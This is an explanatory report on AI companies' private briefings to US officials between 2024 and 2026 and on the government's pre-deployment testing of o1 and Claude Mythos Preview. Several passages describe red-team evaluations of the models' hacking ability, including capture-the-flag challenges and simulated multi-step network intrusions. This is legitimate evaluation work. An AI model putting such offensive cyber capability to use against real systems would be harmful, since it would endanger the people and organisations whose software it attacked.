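The press reported much more about the model than about the meetings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Strawberry AI is reportedly the secret sauce behind next-gen Orion* summarises what was known that week:

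- Strawberry could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before, and OpenAI had also designed it for programming.
- Two people involved in the project expected a chatbot version as early as the autumn, though it was uncertain whether that version would be ready in 2024. It would be a distilled model, meaning a smaller one that imitates the original and costs less to run.
- OpenAI was using Strawberry to produce training data for Orion, its planned successor to GPT-4.
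- OpenAI staff had shown it solving Connections, a word puzzle in The New York Times.

The word puzzle demonstration was for OpenAI's own staff, and there is no evidence that officials saw it. The Decoder also linked Strawberry to an earlier Reuters report of an internal OpenAI system that scored over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems. That link was a guess, and it doesn't show that anyone presented the score to the government.

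Some aggregator sites later misreported The Information's story, writing that OpenAI had shown Strawberry to the NSA. The Information had reported a demonstration to "American national security officials", which could include people from the White House, the Pentagon, the Energy Department or any of the intelligence agencies. The error probably came from the similarity between "national security officials" and "National Security Agency", and it may have seemed more plausible because OpenAI had recently appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board. NSA staff may have attended, but the agency's first documented role came months later, when its experts helped with the joint test of o1.

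OpenAI's purpose in holding the meetings is also unknown. There is circumstantial evidence for a sales motive, because the company was looking for customers in the same part of government. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reported in October that GPT-4 was central to a partnership between Microsoft, the data company Palantir and several defence and intelligence agencies. The partners had agreed in August to offer AI services on classified systems. But OpenAI was also under pressure over safety, which gave it good reason to show officials a powerful model early, and it may have had both motives.

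### From a Senate letter to signed agreements

The public record of the testing agreements begins before the report about Strawberry. On 22 July 2024, five senators sent Altman a letter with twelve questions about safety and employment practices at OpenAI (U.S. Senate, 2024). In the ninth, they asked whether OpenAI would commit to making its next foundation model available to government agencies for testing before deployment. Their footnote cites a Politico article about Britain's testing institute. One of the five was Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and had hosted a dinner for Altman in May 2023. After a year of friendly briefings, he evidently still thought testing was necessary.

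OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July. Altman then wrote on X that his team "has been working with the US AI Safety Institute" on an agreement to provide early access to OpenAI's next foundation model, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported on 1 August. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman next OpenAI model will first undergo safety checks* noted that he gave few details and that OpenAI had a similar arrangement with Britain.

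The US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August, two days after the Strawberry story. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were memoranda of understanding with no legal force. A company could therefore withdraw, or give testers too little time, without breaking the law.

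### The release of o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public model from the Strawberry work, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI (2024) called the model "a new level of AI capability" for complex reasoning, but acknowledged that GPT-4o would remain better for many common uses. OpenAI had given the US and British institutes early access to a "research version". The American agreement came only two weeks before the release, so the US institute had little time for tests unless its access began before the signing.

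The model that people could use in September was weaker than the one behind the best-known scores. OpenAI published results for both o1-preview and the fuller o1, which was still in development:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, high-school mathematics competition | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH, competition problems | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
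| Codeforces, competitive programming rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

The percentages are for one attempt per problem. OpenAI reports GPT-4o's average AIME score as 12% in its main text and 9.3% in its results table, but the improvement is large with either figure. On the science test, o1 also scored higher than the experts with doctorates whom OpenAI recruited for comparison.

OpenAI also entered a version with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for high-school students. It scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem, ranking in the 49th percentile. It would have scored about 362, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000 submissions per problem.

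Altman was at the White House on the day of the release, with executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The press secretary said they discussed cooperation between government and business, the workforce, and the industry's need for permits, according to The Washington Times (2024). Her summary doesn't mention o1, but it shows that OpenAI was in talks about infrastructure during the same weeks, which matters for any guess about why the company had shown officials an unreleased model.

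### The National Security Memorandum

On 24 October Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security that gave the US institute a more formal role. It made the Commerce Department, acting through the institute, the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing, according to the archived text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). The institute would lead unclassified tests before release for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems acting autonomously. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks, and other agencies would develop classified tests in their own fields.

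Biden also gave the institute 180 days, until late April 2025, to seek voluntary preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release (Center for Health Security, 2024).

The memorandum came after the Strawberry meetings, but they can't have prompted it, because Biden had already ordered it in section 4.8 of his October 2023 executive order. A demonstration might have changed some of the wording or influenced the classified annex, which outsiders can't see, but no public evidence suggests that it did either.

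### The joint test of o1

The two institutes tested o1 for a limited period before its release on 5 December 2024 and gave OpenAI their findings in advance. They published the findings on 18 December. For comparison, they ran the same kinds of tests on o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the testers' software gave the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model wrote a command, the software ran it on an isolated computer, and the model received the result before choosing its next step. Staff first tried the set-up on practice tasks and corrected problems with the prompts. They then ran the full set, made more corrections and ran it again.

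The US institute tested hacking skills with Cybench, a public set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges from four competitions. Each required the model to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a program or a cipher. The model had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. Experts from the NSA and CISA then read records of the attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were and what the models could do in practice.

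| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: cyber challenges solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber tasks at the level of a technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber tasks at the level of a security apprentice | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 50% | 67% |
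| UK: general reasoning tasks | 57% | 58% |

The technical report's overview puts o1's score on the apprentice-level tasks at 46%, but its detailed results and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both put it at 36%. In biology, the US institute found that o1 did about as well as the best comparison models on multiple-choice research questions. o1 did better when it could use bioinformatics tools, especially on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

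Overall, NIST described o1 as largely on a par with the comparison models, except in cryptography challenges. Its advantage there was small. On Cybench, o1 solved 18 challenges, including every one that any other model solved and three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of the three in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in only one, so the evidence of a real advantage is much stronger for the first than for the last. Competition organisers had built weaknesses into these puzzles, and solving them is far easier than breaking the encryption that protects a bank. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

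"On a par" sounds very different from "a new level of AI capability", partly because OpenAI and the institutes used different comparisons. OpenAI compared o1 with its own GPT-4o, while the institutes' headline figures compared it with the best available model, often Anthropic's. On Cybench, o1 also clearly outperformed GPT-4o, scoring 45% against 27.5%. The tasks differed too, as OpenAI's figures came mostly from exams and contests with definite answers, while the institutes tested whether a model could complete practical jobs with software tools. An official who had seen Strawberry solve hard mathematical problems could easily have overestimated its hacking ability.

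The institutes' figures could also be too low. Their early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and their workarounds didn't solve every problem. The testers also spent much less on each task than a human worker would have cost. The British institute said it could not establish the upper limit of o1's abilities. It had only two expert-level tasks, and none at the level of a state-backed hacking team.

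Models have since improved so much that by June 2026 o1 ranked 124th of the 248 models in Epoch AI's *o1*. It scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while the best model scored 55%.

### Whether the demonstration led to the agreements

Several writers connected the Strawberry meetings with the testing agreements as soon as both were public. DailyAI's *OpenAI strikes security deal with US government, eyes $100 billion valuation* (2024) suggested that the demonstration "might have formed part of" the new deal. McKay wrote more cautiously in *OpenAI Has Demonstrated "Strawberry" AI Capabilities to U.S. National Security Officials* that the demonstration fitted OpenAI's plan to give the government early access. Neither offered evidence beyond the timing and the similar subject matter.

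There are some reasons to take the idea seriously. The model that came out of Strawberry was one of the first to which OpenAI gave the institutes early access. In its September announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its "federal government collaboration" to match the new models' capabilities, and it mentioned the agreements in the next paragraph. Officials who had watched Strawberry might also have pressed to test it themselves.

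But such an agreement was likely even without a demonstration. OpenAI had promised safety testing in 2023, and the US institute existed largely to evaluate advanced models. In July 2024, the senators had asked for government access, citing the British institute as an example. OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation after the rushed GPT-4o tests and the resignation in May of the two leaders of its long-term safety team. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that the agreements came amid a growing push for regulation, including a disputed California bill. A company that hoped to avoid binding rules had a reason to show that voluntary testing could work.

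Anthropic's agreement is the best evidence against the stronger version of the claim. The institute announced it on the same day as OpenAI's and described the two in the same terms. Strawberry was OpenAI's model, so a demonstration of it can't easily explain why Anthropic signed. In its announcement, NIST tied the tests to Biden's executive order and the companies' voluntary commitments, and didn't mention any demonstration. But officials might well have left out a confidential meeting, so the omission is weak evidence.

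The order of events can't settle the question, because the only published date for the meetings is "this summer", and Altman's post shows that talks with the institute were under way by 1 August but not when they began. Meetings in June could have come before the talks. Meetings in mid-August would have been too late to start the talks, though they might still have affected the final terms. The talks could also have led to the demonstration, if the institute's staff or their colleagues asked to see what they would be testing. Or both could have had the same cause, since a company about to release a powerful model has reasons to show it to officials and to arrange outside tests.

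Most likely, the government and OpenAI would have reached an agreement anyway, and the demonstration affected at most its timing or terms. Even that effect is inferred, and confirming it would take a dated record of the meetings, drafts of the agreement from before and after them, or an account from someone who took part in the negotiations.

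## The January 2025 briefing and the turn to government use

OpenAI's next widely reported preview for officials took place on 30 January 2025, ten days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. OpenAI (2025) had announced it on 13 January in its Economic Blueprint, a set of proposals for American AI policy. The company wrote that Altman would launch this work at a gathering in Washington to "preview the state of AI advancement and how it can drive economic growth". By the end of that week, Transformer's *AI's big infrastructure week* had cited a New York Times report that Altman would demonstrate new technology to lawmakers and officials.

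### How an announced event came to look secret

On 19 January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* called the event a "closed-door briefing for U.S. government officials". The story began with a rumour that a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" within weeks. A super-agent could take on a complex job, such as building new payment software, and deliver a finished product. Axios mentioned the briefing in the next line. It didn't report that Altman would show super-agents there, but readers could easily assume so.

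Unnamed people in the US government and leading AI companies told Axios that the companies had been exceeding projections in recent months. Axios did not say how many people made this claim or what positions they held. It reported that several OpenAI staff had told friends they were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress, an account that was probably second-hand. Axios also gave reasons for doubt. Investors gain from exaggerating small advances, and customers won't trust agents that make things up. Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, had complained two days earlier about "vague AI hype" and pointed to many unsolved research problems.

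Transformer had listed a deal between OpenAI and Axios among that week's agreements between AI companies and the media. There is no public evidence that the deal affected the story.

Some of the caution disappeared as the news spread. SiliconANGLE's headline, *OpenAI CEO to brief US officials on advanced AI agents* (2025), stated the subject of the briefing as fact, although the article's first sentence kept the word "possibly".

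### What OpenAI showed and to whom

The event took place in rented office space near the Capitol, and the guests included journalists, one of them from DFD, a Politico technology newsletter. DFD's *Sam Altman's changing pitch to Washington* (2025) names Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, Senator Mike Rounds and Lynne Parker, a White House technology adviser, among the guests. *The AI Deep State?* (Kyrylenko, 2025), an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, relays a longer list from Axios that adds White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, former Treasury official Wally Adeyemo and former congressman Patrick McHenry. None of these people ran an intelligence or military agency, so the known audience differed from the "national security officials" who saw Strawberry.

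The next day, Axios (2025) described an "off-the-record demo" through which OpenAI wanted to show how the country could get the most economic benefit from AI and to prepare leaders in Washington so that its coming abilities would surprise them less.

The briefing didn't stay secret for long. Axios' *Altman gives AI show-and-tell to D.C. power players* (2025) carried a photograph credited to OpenAI, and the press reported Altman's remarks within a day. Once the product went on sale three days after the event, reporters quoted the demonstration itself. This looks more like an embargo, in which reporters agree to hold a story until a set time, than a lasting off-the-record agreement, though the exact terms aren't public.

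The product was Deep Research, an agent that gathers information from the web and writes reports. *OpenAI unveils AI tool that can do research online*, a New York Times story in Deccan Herald, describes a demonstration by Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer. He asked the tool to help an imaginary Senate staff member prepare for a hearing on Albert Einstein's nomination as energy secretary. The tool ran a search, used the results to choose further searches, and combined what it found into a report with citations. The report covered Einstein's background and personality and suggested five questions for a senator to ask. Weil said that Deep Research needed 5 to 30 minutes for work that might take a person 30 minutes to 30 days.

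The task suited both the audience and the tool. Einstein's life is so well documented that good sources are easy to find, and nobody was going to act on the report. OpenAI acknowledged that Deep Research could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey its own uncertainty. Those weaknesses would matter much more to a staff member researching an obscure official with a disputed record. As with the post-office bill in 2023, officials learned nothing about hacking or weapons.

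On the day of the event, Axios (2025) reported that OpenAI had never before shown US officials new technology ahead of its release. That can't be right if the earlier reports about GPT-4 and Strawberry are accurate.

### How the products compared with the expectations

OpenAI released three products within about ten days. Operator, an agent that could order groceries or book a restaurant table online, came out about a week before the briefing. A cheaper reasoning model called o3-mini came out the day after the briefing. Deep Research followed on 2 February, at first only for subscribers paying $200 a month.

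Axios had given three examples of what a super-agent might do: build and deliver payment software on request, analyse a possible investment from thousands of sources, and plan a staff retreat. OpenAI had designed neither Deep Research nor Operator for the first, but Deep Research partly matched the second and Operator could handle parts of the third. An unnamed "AI insider" in the same story had praised AI's ability to do "deep research", so at least one source may have known which product was coming.

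Google had introduced a research agent under the same name in December, as The Washington Times (2025) noted. Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, attended the briefing and called it a "dog-and-pony show" for technology that other laboratories seemed to have demonstrated already. He was right that there was a precedent, but that doesn't show which company had the better tool.

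Altman's estimate of the tool's importance was almost impossible to check. He thought it could do "a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks in the world" (Axios, 2025), which could mean anything from 1% to 9%. If the percentage refers to the value of the work, even 1% would be worth more than $1 trillion a year. At the briefing, he had called a similar figure "my intuition", according to Kyrylenko.

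The press was sceptical before the event. In *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, published in Fortune on 21 January, Meyer (2025) found "more than a whiff of hype" in the Axios story. Altman had tried to lower expectations the day before, writing that hype on Twitter was "out of control again" and that OpenAI had not built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with human-level or greater abilities, and would not deploy it the next month. Meyer pointed out that Altman had himself contributed to the excitement less than three weeks earlier by posting a six-word story implying that AI might soon surpass human intelligence.

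Meyer also described a dispute over o3, the reasoning model behind Deep Research. In December, OpenAI had announced that o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematical problems on which models such as GPT-4 scored less than 2%. Critics then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could access many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, the research group that compiled it, said it had withheld some problems from OpenAI, which had agreed orally not to train on the others. The dispute shows why officials should ask who paid for a test and who saw the questions beforehand, though it doesn't prove that the score was wrong.

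### What advance publicity did for OpenAI

When the press reports an off-the-record preview before it happens, the company gets attention without making a claim that anyone can check. Readers learn that officials are about to see something important, but the officials haven't seen it yet and may have agreed not to describe it afterwards. The company can also decline to comment. OpenAI didn't answer when Meyer asked whether it was the company with the super-agents.

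Investors also read such stories. *What AGI hype means for Washington* (2025), a newsletter from the same month, noted that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 subscriptions and needed more capital than Altman had imagined. It also suggested that Altman can ask the government for more if AGI seems close.

But this kind of publicity can backfire, because people who expect a super-agent will probably find a research assistant disappointing. Altman's post suggests he saw the risk. There is also no evidence that OpenAI gave Axios the story, and the company's own announcement was about economic growth.

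OpenAI's policy aims are easier to document. Transformer reported that, in the Blueprint, the company proposed that developers voluntarily work with the federal government on testing models in exchange for exemption from state regulation of the same risks. *Star-Spangled AI*, by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, describes the Blueprint as a pivot for OpenAI, which had stressed the importance of government oversight two years earlier.

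At the briefing Altman also argued for more computing power. Shares in American technology companies had just fallen sharply, because China's DeepSeek appeared to have matched OpenAI's results at a much lower cost. Guests asked what this meant for OpenAI's plans, and he replied that the country still needed expensive infrastructure to stay ahead. Nobody in the room challenged him, according to DFD. Burgum, one of the most senior guests, was already an ally. Altman had relied on their relationship while courting Trump, according to a New York Times report in Business Standard (2025).

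### Policy and purchases in 2025

Several decisions that might look like results of the briefing had begun before it.

| Step | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Los Alamos begin studying the use of generative AI in a working laboratory | Mid-2024 | Before the briefing |
| OpenAI forms a partnership with Anduril, a defence technology company | December 2024 | Before the briefing |
| Trump revokes the 2023 executive order | 20 January 2025 | Before the briefing |
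| Trump orders an AI action plan | 23 January 2025 | Before the briefing |
| OpenAI announces its agreement with the national laboratories | 30 January 2025 | At the briefing, so agreed earlier |
| The Defense Department awards OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million | June 2025 | After the briefing |
| The Defense Department awards Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each | July 2025 | After the briefing |
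| The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | After the briefing, but ordered before it |

When Trump revoked the 2023 order, companies no longer had to give the government their safety test results, as Meyer noted. The voluntary testing agreements with the US institute remained, but officials had lost a source of information that didn't depend on a company's goodwill. This probably made voluntary briefings more important to them.

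The laboratory agreement would let government scientists set their own tasks. OpenAI and Microsoft would install o1 or a related reasoning model on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Axios. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, could also use it. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said the models would help the laboratory respond to increasingly complex threats.

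The Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, kept working with OpenAI. The department's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called close work with the government "essential to unlocking AI's full potential". At the end of 2025, OpenAI and the department signed a memorandum of understanding that covered information sharing and set out how to reach further agreements as specific projects took shape.

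The Defense Department's contracts were for prototypes, and the $200 million was a ceiling for each company, not a guaranteed payment. The four contracts together could be worth up to $800 million. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI received the same ceiling as OpenAI although they hadn't organised the January event, so the briefing can't easily explain the programme. Concern about China probably helped American sellers more. The House of Representatives had banned its staff from using DeepSeek on their devices, and DFD took the ban as a sign that the American industry was secure as a government supplier.

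Influence on the AI Action Plan is harder to rule out. Trump's order called for a plan within 180 days, and Lehane began OpenAI's proposals for it by quoting the order's goal of American "global dominance" in AI. The finished plan gave CAISI a central role in testing frontier models for national security risks and supported faster construction of data centres. OpenAI had wanted both, but CAISI was already testing models and many other companies wanted data centres. The plan gave OpenAI less on state regulation than it had asked for in the Blueprint. It directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out certain funds, but didn't exempt companies from those rules.

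The administration became no more cautious in public after the briefing. Less than two weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

### What officials knew from other sources

Ben Buchanan, formerly the special adviser on AI in Biden's White House, discussed the government's expectations in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times on 4 March 2025. According to Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*, he thought AGI might be only a few years away and would probably arrive during Trump's second term. He also noted that the Defense Department had been deeply involved from the start in earlier technologies such as the microprocessor and GPS, but not in modern AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*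 (2025) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had raised a similar concern just before leaving office, warning that private companies were developing AI outside government and its system of security clearances.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan traced his views to published research rather than private demonstrations. He said the strongest technical signal was a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In the paper's fitted curve, a language model's prediction error is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing power used in training. Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by about 11%. GPT-3, which OpenAI released a few months later, gave him further evidence that large investments would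 pay off.

That was enough to convince Buchanan and several colleagues before they joined the administration in 2021, although they couldn't yet prove their case to others. They spent the next two years preparing restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. The restrictions took effect in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Officials justified them by citing the chips' uses in nuclear weapons work and code-breaking, so supporters didn't need to believe that AGI was near.

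The paper and GPT-3 both came from OpenAI, so even this knowledge originated in a company. Outside researchers could still read the paper and test its conclusions, which they can't do with a closed demonstration. Published trends can support a forecast that models will keep improving, but an official who wants to know what a particular unreleased model can do has to ask its developer or test it.

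The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* notes that Sullivan met the leaders of all the frontier laboratories and sought a wide range of expert opinions. Outsiders can't tell how much of his January warning came from those leaders. Axios' unnamed sources said that companies were "exceeding projections". That claim probably came from inside the industry, even if a government official repeated it, because few people outside it would have known.

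### Why critics expected more policy

Klein said that people from AI laboratories and from government had been telling him for months that AGI was about to arrive. He wanted to know what they planned to do about it, especially about jobs. He said Buchanan had been at the "nerve center" of the government's information, and that someone there must have thought about the labour market. Buchanan had few concrete answers, according to Marketing AI Institute. In *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) observed that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously and asked, more broadly, what that would mean in practice.

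Some critics doubted that the government knew AGI was coming. In a LessWrong discussion of the interview, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, one commenter argued that officials who truly believed the companies' forecasts would have taken drastic action, such as nationalising the laboratories. Others replied that a government is too large to know something in the way a person does, and that Trump's team had deliberately broken with its predecessor's institutional knowledge. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues instead that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm existing AI does, while they use public money and power to push American companies ahead.

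The charge of inaction is fair on jobs but not on AI policy as a whole. Besides imposing the chip restrictions, the Biden administration hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build up its capacity, Buchanan told ChinaTalk. In its final week, it opened federal land to very large AI data centres.

Buchanan and others had worked out the case for chip restrictions by 2020. He attributes the slow pace to the need for many agencies to agree to a policy that would cost a large American company sales in China, and to a chronic shortage of money at the Commerce Department office that enforces such rules. If he is right, what officials knew had little to do with the delay, and more demonstrations would not have removed the main obstacles.

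He was more worried about whether the military and intelligence agencies could adopt new models quickly. He compared AI to the tank, which the British and French invented during the First World War but the Germans used more effectively at the start of the Second. Contracts and laboratory agreements address that problem directly but do little for the workers Klein was asking about. OpenAI had added proposals for workforce development to the Blueprint on 20 February, twelve days before the interview.

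## The Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber briefings, spring 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each briefed US officials on a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic began its briefings before it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal staff on 21 April, a week after it started offering the model to vetted customers. Far more is public about these briefings than about the Strawberry briefings, because Anthropic confirmed its own, reporters named several of the agencies, and a British government institute published its own tests of Mythos.

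### Warnings before the launch

On 29 March, Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that its unreleased model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The story cited an unspecified number of "top AI and government officials". Fortune had meanwhile obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post that described the model as far ahead of all others in cyber ability.

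It is less clear when the warnings began. Fortune (2026) wrote on 10 April that they had started at least a month earlier, citing Axios, but the Axios story of 29 March gives no starting date. A company spokesperson said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials on the model's full capabilities "prior to any external release", according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. By 7 April, many of Anthropic's partner companies had been using the model for several weeks. If "external release" includes the partners' access, officials heard about Mythos by roughly mid-March, but if it means the public announcement, they may have heard only days before it.

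Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that on launch day a company official listed CISA, the Commerce Department and "a broader array of actors" among those briefed, but wouldn't say whether the Pentagon was included. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) identifies CAISI as one of the Commerce bodies briefed. The public accounts don't mention a demonstration, so these may have been spoken briefings.

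About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with technology chiefs and asked how secure AI models were and how to respond to cyberattacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was on the call with Sam Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft and two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relays this account from CNBC, which relied on two anonymous sources.

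TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Vance, who had been dismissive of safety worries in Paris 14 months earlier, grew more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos. The article gives no date or source for the briefing.

In the week of the launch, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting. The two officials warned the banks about the cyber risks of Anthropic's model, according to two sources cited in RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. The government also asked banks with access to Mythos to use it to look for flaws, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by heise online. Bessent had been on the earlier call, so he knew about the problem before the public did. This link between a warning and official action is much closer than any found for Strawberry.

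### Why Anthropic briefed a government it was suing

Anthropic was in court against the same government throughout these weeks. In contract talks early in 2026, the Pentagon had demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to remove its software from their work for the department.

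President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The company sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin blocked enforcement of the order, according to an Associated Press story in Newsmax. In April, Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts but could still do business with the rest of the government.

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and policy chief, confirmed the briefings at a conference in mid-April. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes them to the risks created by the model's capabilities. Clark also said at the conference that he expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months. A year to 18 months after that, he said, Chinese developers would offer the same abilities in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If he was right, civilian agencies had little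 time to repair their software, and a dispute over military contracts was a poor reason to leave them unprepared.

Anthropic also had something to gain. Axios's *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cites an administration official who said that every department except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models. The Energy Department, for example, worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid and had no stake in the argument over weapons. A second official accused Anthropic of using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government" and said it was succeeding. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a warning agencies found useful would also win the company allies.

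On 17 April, Amodei met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, both sides went in hoping to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with other departments. The White House called it an "introductory meeting" and said it had covered collaboration and "shared approaches and protocols". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration was seeking wider access to the model. Neither side said Amodei presented new findings, so the meeting looks more like a negotiation over access than a capability briefing.

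When asked about the meeting that day, Trump said he had no idea whether it had happened. Four days later he said his administration would get along with Anthropic "just fine", as The Daily Upside's *Anthropic, White House Patch Relationship As Mythos Shakes Up Status Quo* reported.

The lawsuit still made officials cautious. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* describes the subject as a "hot potato" in the administration, and several people declined to discuss it because of the litigation.

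### The flaws that Anthropic reported

In its April announcement, Anthropic wrote that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. Many were critical, and every major operating system and web browser had some. The company described three cases that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for being very secure. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The third was a group of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers.

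Anthropic published a cryptographic hash for many of the flaws that developers had not yet repaired. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document changes the code. When the company later releases the details of a flaw, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written them by April. This commits the company to specific claims without helping attackers, though a hash can't show that the flaw is real.

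Anthropic claimed somewhat more in speech than in writing. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that Mythos could find "tens of thousands" of vulnerabilities. In its announcement, Anthropic said the model had already found thousands. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

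Anthropic gave the model to 11 other organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They could use it to check their own systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. Although the figure is Anthropic's own, it is harder to inflate than a result from the company's laboratory because it rests on many organisations examining code they knew well.

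### What British testers found

The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute chose the tasks, so the results don't have the selection problem of a demonstration in which the company chooses what to show.

The first set of tests consisted of capture-the-flag challenges at several levels of difficulty, like those the institutes had given o1 in 2024. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model had completed any expert-level challenge before April 2025.

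Each challenge tests only one skill, so the institute also built simulated computer networks on which a model has to link many steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At Anthropic's announced prices, before any discount, an attempt that used them all would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many the model read and how many it wrote.

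| Result on "The Last Ones" | Mythos Preview | Next-best model (Claude Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 16 |
| Attempts completed from start to finish, out of 10 | 3 | 0 |

Mythos was the first model to finish the exercise, and it was still improving when it reached the token limit, so the institute expected better results with more computation. It failed the second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. The model got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first, so the institute cautioned that the failure didn't show it was weak at industrial systems.

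Both simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no staff watching for intruders and little defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The testers also gave it a way into the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

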